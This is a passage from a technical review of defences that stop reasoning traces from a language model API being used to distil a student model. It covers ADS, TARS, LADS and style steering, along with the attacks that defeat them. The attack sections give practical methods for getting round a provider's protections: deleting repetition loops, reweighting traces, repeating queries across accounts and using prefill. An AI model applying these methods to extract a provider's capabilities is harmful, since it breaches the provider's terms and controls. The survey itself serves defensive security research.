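With only two possible tokens, this quantity is 0.02 if the student gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, and 1.62 if it gives it 0.1. Ding and colleagues found that students gave conversational remarks unusually low probabilities throughout training, so these remarks had a large influence on the weights despite containing little mathematics. That influence may not be helpful, and removing the remarks could even improve the training data if they only distract the student. But Lippmann and Yang's results support the idea that small students benefit from this reflective style.

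The second change puts the result of a step before the calculation. In the seat problem, a normal trace multiplies 12 by eight and then gives the total of 96 seats. A PART trace would give the 96 first and then show the multiplication. A reader can check the step in either order, but a student that copies the PART order has to produce 96 before it has done the calculation.

Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite sample traces in this way, then trained a rewriter with only 1.5 billion weights on the results. They estimate that it would add about 4% to the computation required by a model as large as R1. To check how much information survived, they searched the rewritten traces for close matches to pieces of the originals and found them for 91% of the pieces, compared with 18% for summaries. Matching text is a weak test of usefulness, since any method that changes few words scores well, but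 a survey of 31 people also favoured PART. Most judged its traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries.

PART keeps most of the information in a trace for the reader, and it has a much smaller effect on students than Ma and colleagues' rewriting. In Ding's experiment, a student with 32 billion weights scored 54.17% on the AIME 2024 competition problems after training on the original traces and 46.88% after training on PART traces. In Lippmann and Yang's experiment, a model of that size solved five of the 30 problems, or 17%, before distillation. If Ding's student started from a similar level, the PART traces still gave it about four fifths of the improvement it got from the original traces.

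### Deleting sentences the attacker won't miss

Hartman and colleagues wanted a defence that attackers would find hard to detect. Their practical method, TARS, deletes a few sentences from the finished trace instead of disturbing every token. It targets "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the reasoning after them.

TARS finds these sentences through the teacher's attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text when the model predicts the next token. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some concentrate it on a few earlier sentences. Hartman and colleagues select the 32 most concentrated heads and score each sentence by how much attention it receives through them from text at least five sentences later. They then sort the sentences by function, using keywords. TARS deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then planning and self-checking, starting with the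 highest-scoring sentences in each group. It never deletes the problem setup or the final answer, so the teacher's accuracy can't change. It also needs no proxy student.

Hartman and colleagues present some evidence that students learn to rely on the same sentences as the teacher. They had the teacher and a Llama student rank the sentences in 128 MATH traces by importance. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after. Distillation therefore added only a little to the agreement, most of which came from the text or from similarities between the models.

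On MATH, a Llama student with three billion weights and a Gemma student with one billion did worse as TARS deleted more sentences from the traces. Deleting random sentences did much less harm. A smaller Llama student, which had learned little from the undefended traces, was hardly affected. None of the three students got worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. With ten deletions per trace, the Gemma student scored 11.9% on MATH. It scored 7.9% with ADS, but at that setting ADS also cut the share of the teacher's traces that were correct from 56% to 36%.

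TARS traces contain far fewer obvious faults than ADS traces. On MATH, 59.5% of ADS traces had long repetitions, compared with 1.0% of undefended traces and 0.7% of TARS traces with ten deletions. But deletions become noticeable in short traces. On GSM8K, a language model judge's rating fell from 4.89 out of 5 for undefended traces to 4.68 after five deletions, 3.12 after ten and 1.73 after fifteen. Ten deletions also raised perplexity about two and a half times, so an attacker could find many of these traces with a simple filter.

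Hartman and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the deletions can move the distribution of the text. If the model depends only on the last m tokens and never gives an available token a probability below γ, then deleting k separate passages, chosen without regard to the text, produces a KL divergence of at most

k · m · ln(1/γ).

The limit grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so it can help the provider think about the trade-off, but it doesn't guarantee that anything stays hidden. With m = 100 and γ = 0.001, it allows a divergence of 691 for a single deletion, far more than an observer would need to distinguish the two kinds of text.

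### Giving different accounts the same random choices

Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), a method from Diao and colleagues, leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. It relies on the fact that a language model's output is a fixed function of the prompt and some random numbers. In the seat problem, the software might draw a number between 0 and 1 and return 24 if it is below 0.7, 72 if it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and 96 otherwise. If every account receives the number 0.83 for this question, they all receive the answer 72. Before the draw, each account still has a 70% chance of receiving 24, because the provider generates the number with a secret key unrelated to the question's difficulty.

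For a single customer, LADS therefore behaves like ordinary sampling. But an attacker with many accounts can't correct a wrong answer by majority vote, since every account receives the same mistake.

Attackers can also vary the wording of a question, so the full version of LADS groups prompts by meaning. The provider converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content and assigns it to the nearest of many groups. It also counts how many questions each account has asked in each group. The group and the count determine the random numbers, so two accounts asking their third question in the same group receive the same ones. These numbers change each time an account asks another question in that group.

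Diao and colleagues tested this with a large Qwen teacher and ten versions of each training question. To simulate grouping errors, they gave versions in the same group the same random numbers only 70% of the time.

| Test and student | Before distillation | Ordinary sampling | LADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
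| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students kept 56% to 81% of the improvement they got from ordinary sampling. The table doesn't include a student trained on one ordinary answer per question, a comparison that would show whether LADS does more than remove the benefit of asking each question ten times.

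The theory doesn't explain these losses either. For K accounts with T requests each, Diao and colleagues' bound on the gap between training and test loss usually shrinks as 1/√(KT), but when prompts fall into N groups, it shrinks as 1/√(NT). The defence therefore makes the bound much worse only when accounts far outnumber groups. The mathematics experiments used 7,500 groups, and few attackers have more accounts than that. The losses probably arose because ten similar questions answered with the same random numbers produced ten similar answers.

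An experiment with image generators suggests that the coordination has to be nearly complete. Diao and colleagues spread a million requests over 50 accounts and scored how much the student's images differed from real photographs, with a lower score meaning a closer match. The score was 8.5 with ordinary sampling and only 9.2 when 70% of the randomness was shared and 70% of requests were grouped correctly. It reached 29.8 when all the randomness was shared and every request was grouped correctly.

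LADS assumes that the attacker spreads similar prompts across many accounts because the provider would notice so many requests from one account. An attacker receives ordinary samples if they can collect everything through one account, or if they work out the groups and send all the prompts in each group from the same account. Asking many different questions once each would also weaken the defence, because the same random numbers produce different text when the prompts differ enough. The attacker can discover the defence by asking the same question from two accounts and comparing the answers.

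### Changing style for suspected attackers

Ngo and Chattopadhyay give ordinary customers the teacher's normal answers and change the style only for accounts that a separate detection system has flagged. The four styles are informal reasoning without backtracking ("scratchpad"), an irrelevant problem at the start ("distractor"), a wrong method tried before the right one ("dead-end"), and dense technical language ("jargon"). A keyed hash of details such as the user, session and time picks a style for each request, so it isn't enough for an attacker to learn to remove one style.

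The provider could ask for these styles in the model's instructions, but an attacker can write a prompt that countermands them. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay tried this, the model dropped the jargon and explained the problem in plain English. They therefore change the model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes for each token. For each style, they collect 200 normal and 200 styled responses to the same problems and subtract the average activations of the first set from those of the second. This gives a direction v, which they scale to length one. While the model writes, they replace the activation x in selected layers with

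x + α‖x‖v,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and α sets the strength. With α = 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as the activation itself. The same plain-English prompt did not remove jargon produced in this way.

Calculating all the method's directions took less than five minutes, and the model generated tokens as quickly as before. The teacher's accuracy changed little, and 0.5% of its responses contained repetitive loops, compared with 10.4% for ADS and 4.5% for DOGe on the same teacher.

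The harm to students was also modest. With an equal mixture of styles, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 9% to just over 11% for three of the students and by 6–7% for the strongest, Qwen3-8B. The effect on multiple-choice questions was much smaller. The distractor style did more harm when used alone, cutting one Qwen student's GSM8K accuracy by up to 32%, and the teacher scored higher with it than with any other style. Mixing the styles makes the defence harder to recognise but reduces the effect of the most harmful style.

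Ngo and Chattopadhyay then tried to clean the traces before training. DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model that replaces words and reorders sentences, did not restore the students' accuracy, because paraphrasing a digression does not remove it. They then told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to remove irrelevant material and write in a plain, consistent tone, without telling it which styles the defence used. This made the traces easy to learn from again, and the students learned more from the cleaned distractor, dead-end and jargon traces than from the uncleaned ones. The cleaning model may have added some clarity of its own. Even so, an attacker needs only a free model of moderate size to undo the defence.

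The detection system also has to catch nearly all of the attacker's requests. When the provider changed the style of no more than half of the training responses, students did about as well as with no defence. Their performance dropped markedly only when the provider changed at least three quarters. An attacker with one undetected account for every flagged one would therefore lose almost nothing.

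### Gradients, likelihood, content or style

These defences rest on different ideas about what a student learns from a trace.

| Defence | What it treats as the useful signal | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|
| ADS | Gradients | Favours tokens that should harm a proxy student |
| PoE | Likelihood | Favours tokens that a proxy also finds likely |
| DOGe | Likelihood | Favours tokens that a proxy finds unlikely |
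| Trace rewriting | Whatever lowers the accuracy of proxy students | Replaces plain wording with jargon |
| PART | Style and order | Removes self-talk and puts results first |
| TARS | Content that guides the reasoning | Deletes planning, doubts and checks |
| LADS | Variety between answers | None for a single account |
| Style steering | Style | Adds digressions, false starts, jargon or informality |

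Some of these defences make opposite changes, yet their papers all report weaker students. PART and TARS remove expressions of doubt, while a typical DOGe trace contains more of them, along with redundant checks. Both results make sense if a student learns best from a consistent way of working, since adding needless doubts and removing useful ones would both disrupt that consistency. But it may also be that almost any large disturbance harms a small student. The strongest evidence that a particular signal matters therefore comes from comparisons with a similar disturbance that lacks it. As controls, Savani and colleagues shuffled the ADS scores, and Hartman and colleagues deleted random sentences. In both cases, the targeted change did more harm.

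The signal that matters also seems to depend on the task. TARS worked on MATH but not on MMLU-Pro, and style steering had a much larger effect on open-ended mathematics than on multiple-choice questions. Hartman and colleagues report that *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), a benchmark of such defences, also found that their effectiveness varies by task. A provider that tuned its defence on school mathematics would therefore need to test it again on other tasks, such as coding and tool use.

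## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

In nearly all of the experiments described so far, the attacker sends each prompt once and trains a student on all the answers. Libon and colleagues point out that the original tests of ADS, DOGe, PART and trace rewriting all work this way. But an attacker who reads the answers may notice that something is wrong with them and change its method. *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark, also uses only the simple attacker and treats its results as upper bounds on the protection a defence can provide. It suggests that an attacker could check answers with an outside solver and discard the wrong ones, or repeat a prompt to work out which defence the provider uses.

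The same problem arose earlier with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a classifier err. Researchers tested their defences against fixed attacks, and, according to Libon and colleagues, stronger attacks that adapted to those defences later broke them.

### Giving useful traces more weight

Allouah and colleagues tested an attacker that only decides how much each trace counts in training. It makes no extra queries and edits nothing. The teacher was the R1-distilled model with seven billion weights, the defences used Qwen2.5-3B as their proxy, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. For each teacher, the researchers trained a passive and an adaptive student on the same traces with the same settings and averaged the results over three random seeds.

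The adaptive student weights each trace in a small batch in proportion to e^{0.5v_grad}, where v_grad is the trace's gradient value. Suppose a sound trace has a value of 2 and a garbled one a value of −4. The sound trace then gets about 20 times the weight of the garbled one. In a batch of six, a single garbled trace among five sound ones accounts for 1% of the total weight, and a single sound trace among five garbled ones accounts for 80%. With equal weighting, each would account for 17%.

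The theorem compares answers to the same prompt, but this attacker has only one answer to each, so in effect it drops the prompts on which the defended teacher did badly. The weights in each batch also add up to one, so six garbled traces in one batch count as much in total as six sound traces in another. To follow the theorem, an attacker would have to collect several answers to each prompt. The experiment therefore measures what a simple way of selecting data can recover, and the theorem's ideal attacker might recover more.

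| Test and teacher | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, undefended | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | −1% |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 50% |
| GSM8K, PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 26% |
| MATH, undefended | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1% |
| MATH, ADS | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 50% |
| MATH, PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 44% |

Allouah and colleagues summarise these results as a gain of roughly 50% from adapting, but only the two ADS results are that large. The 3.9-point gain for PoE on MATH could be due to chance, because the passive student's average there has a standard error of 2.9 points.

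Reweighting made almost no difference to students of the undefended teacher, so its benefit against ADS and PoE comes from avoiding the damage those defences do, not from improving training in general.

Comparing adaptive students gives a better idea of how much protection is left. On GSM8K, ADS lowered the adaptive student's accuracy by 5.2 points and the teacher's by 5.1. PoE lowered the student's by 7.3 points and the teacher's by 5.6. ADS had looked about five points better than PoE against passive students. PoE was two points ahead against adaptive ones, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so the experiment doesn't show which defence is stronger.

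An attacker also cares about how much the student improves on its starting model. Dao and colleagues measured the same Llama model at 43.5% on GSM8K and 9.7% on MATH without distillation. All four passive students of the defended teachers scored below those figures, so a provider that looked only at passive results would conclude that the defences had removed the whole benefit of distillation. The adaptive students scored above them and retained between 45% and 67% of the improvement despite the defences. These shares are approximate because the baseline comes from a different experiment.

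The adaptive scores are a lower bound on leakage only for this student and these traces. The benefit of distillation and the effect of the defence may both differ for a larger student or in another subject.

### Changing the size of the proxy

The provider's choice of proxy could also affect these results. Allouah and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with the same teacher and student but used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a proxy half the size of the original.

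| Defence, proxy and strength | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS, 3B, λ = 0.052 | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% |
| ADS, 1.5B, λ = 0.052 | 21.4% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| ADS, 1.5B, λ = 0.027 | 81.6% | 39.8% | 51.7% |
| PoE, 3B, γ = 0.65 | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% |
| PoE, 1.5B, γ = 0.65 | 78.0% | 45.2% | 52.9% |

With the smaller proxy, the original strength of ADS ruined the teacher's accuracy, so a provider that changes its proxy has to tune ADS again. After retuning, the teacher was about as accurate as with the larger proxy. The passive student scored about five points higher than with the larger proxy, while the adaptive student's score hardly changed. In this case, the choice of proxy affected the result of the passive test but made almost no difference to an attacker who reweights.

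With the smaller proxy, the teacher lost another 3.6 points under PoE, and both students learned more. PoE can only protect abilities that the proxy lacks, so in principle a weaker proxy lets it protect more of the teacher's abilities, but that advantage did not appear here. There are no error margins for the smaller proxy, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### Queries, prompts and access

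The attacker in these tests has limits unrelated to the defence. It has about 5,200 prompts, sends each one once, and receives only text. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence has no clear meaning unless it specifies such limits. They describe an attacker by its query budget Q, its data budget D and its interface profile P.

An attacker that can make more calls than it has prompts (Q larger than D) can send some prompts more than once. If Q is smaller than D, it has to choose which prompts to send. Earlier research on copying language models usually gave the attacker a single budget, with one query for each prompt. Separating the two limits is useful because the number of good prompts depends on the effort of writing or finding them, while the number of calls depends on money, the provider's rate limits, and how well the attacker can evade those limits.

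The interface profile P describes what the API allows. Its inputs include the prompt, any system prompt, settings such as temperature, earlier turns in the conversation, and whether the attacker can write the start of the reply. The profile also covers how the provider changes the output before returning it, such as by filtering, shortening or summarising it. Finally, it records whether the attacker receives only text or also token probabilities and tool calls.

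Work on the attacker's own computers is free under this scheme, so Allouah and colleagues' reweighting requires no larger budget than the passive attack.

Libon and colleagues then retested ADS with the models and training settings from its original paper. They fixed D at 5,231 GSM8K prompts, varied the other limits, and concentrated on settings at which the defended teacher still solved at least 70% of the test. At the strongest of these settings, the teacher's accuracy had fallen by about 20% and the passive student's by about 40%, which left the student worse than it was before distillation.

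### Deleting repeated text

ADS often makes the teacher repeat itself. Once the teacher has written the same odd token several times, it becomes more likely to write it again, and the loop can continue until the answer reaches its length limit. In one trace from Libon and colleagues, the teacher has to work out how long a man spends on his dog each day if he takes it on two half-hour walks and spends a fifth of an hour feeding it. The teacher correctly adds 60 and 12 to get 72 minutes, then writes "xD" on line after line.

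The simplest attack removes these loops with fixed rules. It shortens any run of five or more identical characters to one, deletes consecutive identical lines, and reduces repeated sequences of up to six tokens to a single copy. It applies these rules to each trace three times. The attacker doesn't need to know how ADS works or make extra queries. This step alone raised the student's accuracy substantially, to above its score without distillation at every setting in the range.

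Libon and colleagues also tried more elaborate cleaning. They had GPT-4o mini list the positions of tokens that looked like noise, then deleted those tokens, so GPT-4o mini couldn't add any reasoning of its own. When they combined this with the repetition rules, the student lost roughly as much accuracy as the teacher. Reweighting produced nearly the same trade against ADS on GSM8K, 5.2 points for 5.1. Two unrelated attacks thus removed most of the advantage that ADS had over serving a less accurate model.

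Other methods helped less. Having the undistilled student model rewrite the traces, given two example rewrites, helped about as much as token deletion when the defence was mild. Inserting phrases such as "hmm" and "wait" added little to the benefit of deleting repetition. Removing every token to which the student assigned a low probability made the results worse. In one example, this filter deleted "Therefore" from a sound calculation about tennis balls but kept a remark about a warm winter in Wisconsin.

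### Why discarding bad traces recovers less

Allouah and colleagues also tested cleaning and found that it recovered much less. They discarded every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row, then trained a passive student on the rest. For this test they generated new traces at slightly different strengths.

| Defence | Passive, all traces | Passive, after discarding | Adaptive, all traces |
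|---|---|---|---|
| ADS, λ = 0.055 | 32.7% | 35.3% | 51.0% |
| PoE, γ = 0.70 | 31.1% | 36.5% | 49.2% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams cleaned the data. Allouah and colleagues' rules discard the whole trace, while repetition deletion removes only the damaged part. In the dog problem, discarding the trace would lose a correct solution, and keeping it unchanged would train the student to write "xD" after solving the problem. Deleting only the loop avoids both problems. Libon and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests, where discarding every trace with a wrong answer helped only marginally.

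When loops are common, an attacker keeps much more useful data by deleting the repetition than by discarding the traces that contain it. At one setting of ADS on MATH, Hartman and colleagues found that repetition made up 628 of the 1,535 tokens in an average trace. Three in five traces were badly repetitive, so an attacker who discarded them would have lost most of its data. Deleting only the repetition would have removed about two fifths of the text and almost nothing useful.

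This explanation is incomplete, because reweighting also treats each trace as a whole but recovered far more than discarding did. The way an attacker identifies bad traces must matter too. A rule about repeated tokens can't detect a wrong step in fluent English, but the gradient value can, at least in part, because such a step may make the student worse on the held-out problems. Reweighting also lets a slightly damaged trace keep some influence instead of removing it.

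Dao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which discards the 20% of traces that the student's original model predicts least well. Against ADS, the filter changed the student's GSM8K score by between −1.4 and +2.7 points. They also tested it against their own defence, CALA, which adds a small trained component to the teacher's final layer and produces more fluent text. As CALA was made stronger, the filter's improvement to the student's score grew from 0.9 to 10.4 points.

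The result for ADS makes sense because loops are easy to predict. On GSM8K, Hartman and colleagues found that ADS traces had 9–18% lower perplexity than undefended ones, although they used stronger settings than Dao and colleagues did. A filter that removes surprising text would tend to keep the loops. CALA's damage may be more a matter of unusual wording, which this filter can remove.

Filtering also reversed the ranking of the two defences. When both teachers solved about 79% of GSM8K, CALA's student scored 47.3% and ADS's scored 50.4% without filtering. With filtering, they scored 51.8% and 50.0%. These are single runs, but they suggest that a defence can do better in a passive test merely because the attacker doesn't try to remove the faults that the defence introduces.

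### Asking the same question again

An attacker who gets a wrong answer can ask again. Libon and colleagues tested this with the total number of queries fixed at the number of prompts, so each repeated question left one fewer query for a new question. The student's accuracy was about the same whether they allowed no repeats or up to three.

The researchers raised the number of queries from one to four times the number of prompts, allowed up to two repeats for each wrong answer, and removed repetition from everything they collected. At the three weakest settings of ADS, using twice as many queries as prompts made the student almost as accurate as one trained on ordinary samples. Extra queries hardly helped at the strongest setting tested, which lies outside the 70% range. At that setting, the teacher failed to solve a third of the prompts even in 16 attempts.

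It is hard to say how many queries a test should allow, and Libon and colleagues base their answer on what the defence costs an honest customer. A customer who needs a correct answer will also have to ask again when the defended teacher gets it wrong. They therefore give the attacker as many queries as honest customers would need to get every prompt right, and call this the matched-utility budget. If the teacher solves prompt i with probability pᵢ, a customer needs 1/pᵢ attempts on average, so the budget is

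Q = Σᵢ 1/pᵢ.

Suppose the teacher solves half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Its accuracy is 70%, and it needs an average of (1.11 + 2)/2, or about 1.56, attempts per prompt. With 5,231 prompts, the attacker gets about 8,140 queries. The hardest prompts affect this number most, since a prompt that the teacher solves one time in 20 adds 20 queries to the budget.

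The matched-utility budget nearly restored the student's full accuracy at the stronger settings in the range. This is a problem for any defence that works by making answers wrong, because the more wrong answers it produces, the more queries the attacker can justify. The budgets should have been somewhat larger, because Libon and colleagues estimated them only from prompts that the teacher solved within 16 attempts. Repeating questions made almost no difference when they lowered the teacher's accuracy by raising its temperature instead of using ADS, so the benefit seems to come from replacing traces that ADS has damaged.

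The comparison with honest customers assumes that both sides can recognise a wrong answer. The attacker in this experiment could, because GSM8K comes with an answer key. A customer with a new mathematics problem usually has no key and may accept a wrong answer. The comparison is fairer for programming, where a customer and an attacker can both run the code. An attacker without a key could ask several times and keep the most common answer, but the tests don't show how well this would work.

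A provider can respond by limiting repeated prompts from each account. LADS would then make extra accounts less useful to the attacker, because corresponding requests from different accounts would return the same answer.

### Choosing the first word of the reply

Libon and colleagues also started every reply with the word "First", using prefill, which lets a customer write the opening of a reply. With the same number of queries, this raised the student's accuracy by about five more points. With larger budgets, the student almost matched one trained on ordinary samples at every setting in the range.

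One word can have this effect because ADS changes the teacher's choice most easily when the teacher's top tokens have similar probabilities. Suppose ADS favours a harmful token by 0.5 on the logarithmic scale it uses to combine scores, at a temperature of 1. If the teacher gives its top token a probability of 0.45 and the harmful one 0.40, the gap on that scale is ln(0.45/0.40), or 0.12, so ADS makes the harmful token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the gap is 2.89, and the teacher's original top token stays ahead.

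ADS often inserts a meaningless token at the start of a trace or paragraph, where a model has many reasonable ways to begin. Setting the first word in advance prevents this damage. Libon and colleagues found that it also made the teacher more certain at later positions, so ADS changed the most likely token less often throughout the trace and more of the answers were correct.

A provider can block this attack by not offering prefill, but other controls may help an attacker in the same way. Libon and colleagues expect any input that makes the teacher's output more predictable to weaken ADS. Temperature is probably one such input, because the ADS formula divides the teacher's log-probabilities by it. A customer who can halve the temperature doubles the weight of those log-probabilities relative to the defence's adjustment.

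### The same attacks on other defences

Asking the same question again works against ADS because each new answer is another chance to get a clean trace. It should work less well against TARS, which deletes selected sentences from every answer. Hartman and colleagues tested both defences on MATH with a one-billion-parameter Gemma student. The attacker asked each question four times and kept the longest correct answer, assuming it had lost the least text. A second version of the attack also removed repetition and, against ADS, kept the shortest correct answer instead.

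| Attack | Student, ADS | Student, TARS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| Longest correct answer | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Choice suited to the defence, with repetition removed | 10.5% | 9.0% |

The attacks recovered up to three points against ADS and nothing against TARS. Hartman and colleagues conclude that TARS is robust and ADS is fragile. But an attacker would use whichever method worked best, and the best student scored 11.9% with TARS and 11.0% with ADS. TARS therefore protected slightly less well, although a difference of about one point could be chance in a single run with 2,480 test problems. The attacks were also poorly suited to TARS, because another answer to the same question will be missing its planning and self-checking too. A more suitable attack would have a second model write those sentences back in.

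The drop in the bottom row (2.8 points before rounding) shows that changing the data can also hurt the attacker. But an attacker can test several methods on held-out problems and keep the best student, so one method's failure doesn't count in the defence's favour.

In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, rewriting every trace with a second model undid the style changes. But the rewriter had 14 billion weights and the teacher had 12 billion, so some of the recovered ability may have come from the rewriter. An attacker with such a model could also have distilled from it directly. The deletion-only method of Libon and colleagues avoids this uncertainty. A version of it would be a useful test of the distractor style, where the digression is separate from the solution.

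ADS is the only defence that researchers have tested against all four of reweighting, repetition deletion, repeated questions and prefill. They have tested PoE against reweighting and discarding traces. Allouah and colleagues point out that the papers on DOGe, PART and trace rewriting didn't test a student that reweights its data.

The results for ADS may also depend on the teacher. Deleting repetition helps an attacker only if the teacher repeats itself. The 7B model repeated itself in most of its MATH traces at the setting that Hartman and colleagues examined. When *Antidistillation is Cheap* applied ADS to the larger Gemma teacher, about one response in ten contained a loop. The two studies used different ADS strengths and tests, but a large commercial model might give an attacker less to delete. Results could also differ outside mathematics. Program code often repeats lines for good reason,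 so the same deletion rules could damage it, although an attacker could check code more easily than most other answers.

These experiments also do not combine the strongest methods. Libon and colleagues cleaned and replaced traces but gave all of them equal weight, and Allouah and colleagues reweighted traces without repairing them. Both teams stopped after supervised fine-tuning, but an attacker could go on to train the student with reinforcement learning.

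## Tests in which the attacker continues with reinforcement learning

Developers of reasoning models usually follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an attacker would do the same with a student trained on stolen traces, so a defence that looks strong straight after distillation might only delay the student.

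### Learning from right and wrong answers

In this kind of RL, the student writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO, the method that Javaheri and colleagues used, weights answer i by

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight attempts at the seat problem reach 24, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that RL therefore learns nothing from the problems that are furthest beyond the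 student.

Accuracy doesn't show how many different problems a model can sometimes solve, so researchers also use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose student A solves half the problems in a test 80% of the time and never solves the rest, while student B solves that same half 60% of the time and the rest 5% of the time.

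| | Pass@1 (accuracy) | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Student A | 40% | 50% |
| Student B | 32.5% | 98% |

A is more accurate, but B has more to gain from reinforcement learning because A never solves the hard problems and so has no successes to learn from. B has a 34% chance of solving a hard problem at least once in a group of eight attempts, and each success makes the next more likely.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether pass@k predicts the result of RL. They put hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights through fine-tuning and RL, which took more than a million GPU hours. For the Llama and Mistral models, accuracy after fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.78 with accuracy after RL, while pass@64 after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.98. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*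 applies this to defences, arguing that a provider should measure how far the stolen outputs raise a student's pass@k, because this indicates how good the student could become.

### Why an attacker would use both methods

Distillation and RL seem to improve a model in different ways. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL made models more accurate on a single attempt, but that the original models, without RL, did better when both had many attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead when each model had 128 attempts. Distilled models could often solve problems that they couldn't solve before distillation.

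The two training objectives suggest why. Distillation lowers D_KL(teacher‖student), which becomes very large if the student almost never writes something that the teacher often writes. The student therefore has to spread its probability over all the teacher's methods, and some of it lands on mistakes. RL is often run with a small bonus β for varied output. If p is the student's distribution over answers and H(p) its entropy, a measure of variety, the student maximises E_p[r] + βH(p). Let p* be the distribution proportional to e^{r/β}, which strongly favours right answers, and let Z be its normalising total. Then

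D_KL(p‖p*) = −E_p[r]/β − H(p) + ln Z.

Maximising the reward plus the bonus is thus the same as minimising this divergence, with the student's distribution as the first argument. This divergence penalises the student for writing wrong answers but barely penalises it for leaving out some of the right ones, so the student can converge on one method that works and lose the others.

This pattern has exceptions. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* that RL improved a strong distilled model even at large k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation widens a student's range only if the teacher provides new knowledge. When a student was trained on a teacher's answers to questions the student could already sometimes solve, it became more accurate but its range did not widen.

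Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on the same questions with each method alone and with both. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva Math, a version of the MATH test.

| Student | Untrained | RL only | Distillation only | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 40.3% | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 64.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
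| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 24.3% | 19.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 14.7% | 13.5% | 21.5% |

Every student did best when it was distilled and then trained with RL, which supports the claim that a capable attacker would use both methods. But distilling before RL added six or seven points for Llama and Gemma and about one point or less for the Qwen models. Kang and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3 models reached nearly the same accuracy after RL whatever fine-tuning came first.

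### Antidistillation sampling before and after

Javaheri and colleagues chose the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, as the student for their main test of ADS, the defence that favours tokens expected to harm a proxy student. The teacher was an RL-trained Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran the defence at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. An appendix repeats the test at the two lower strengths with Llama-3.2-3B as the student and a Qwen teacher with seven billion weights.

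| Traces used for distillation | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| ADS, teacher down 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| ADS, teacher down 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| ADS, teacher down 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

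The two lower strengths reduced the Qwen student's score by three and seven points before RL, but the difference disappeared after it. At the highest strength, a gap of six points remained after RL, but the teacher was producing mostly nonsense at that setting. RL can plausibly repair this sort of damage because an answer that drifts into garbled text earns no reward and becomes less likely.

The Qwen result is nevertheless poor evidence that RL breaks ADS. After RL, the student trained on undefended traces scored only 0.3 points higher than the one trained without the teacher's outputs, so ADS had almost no benefit to remove. The students were bound to finish close together unless the defended traces did lasting harm. The best evidence for the paper's claim comes from Minerva Math alone, where undefended traces added 2.5 points after RL and the students of the two mildly defended teachers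 kept nearly all of that gain.

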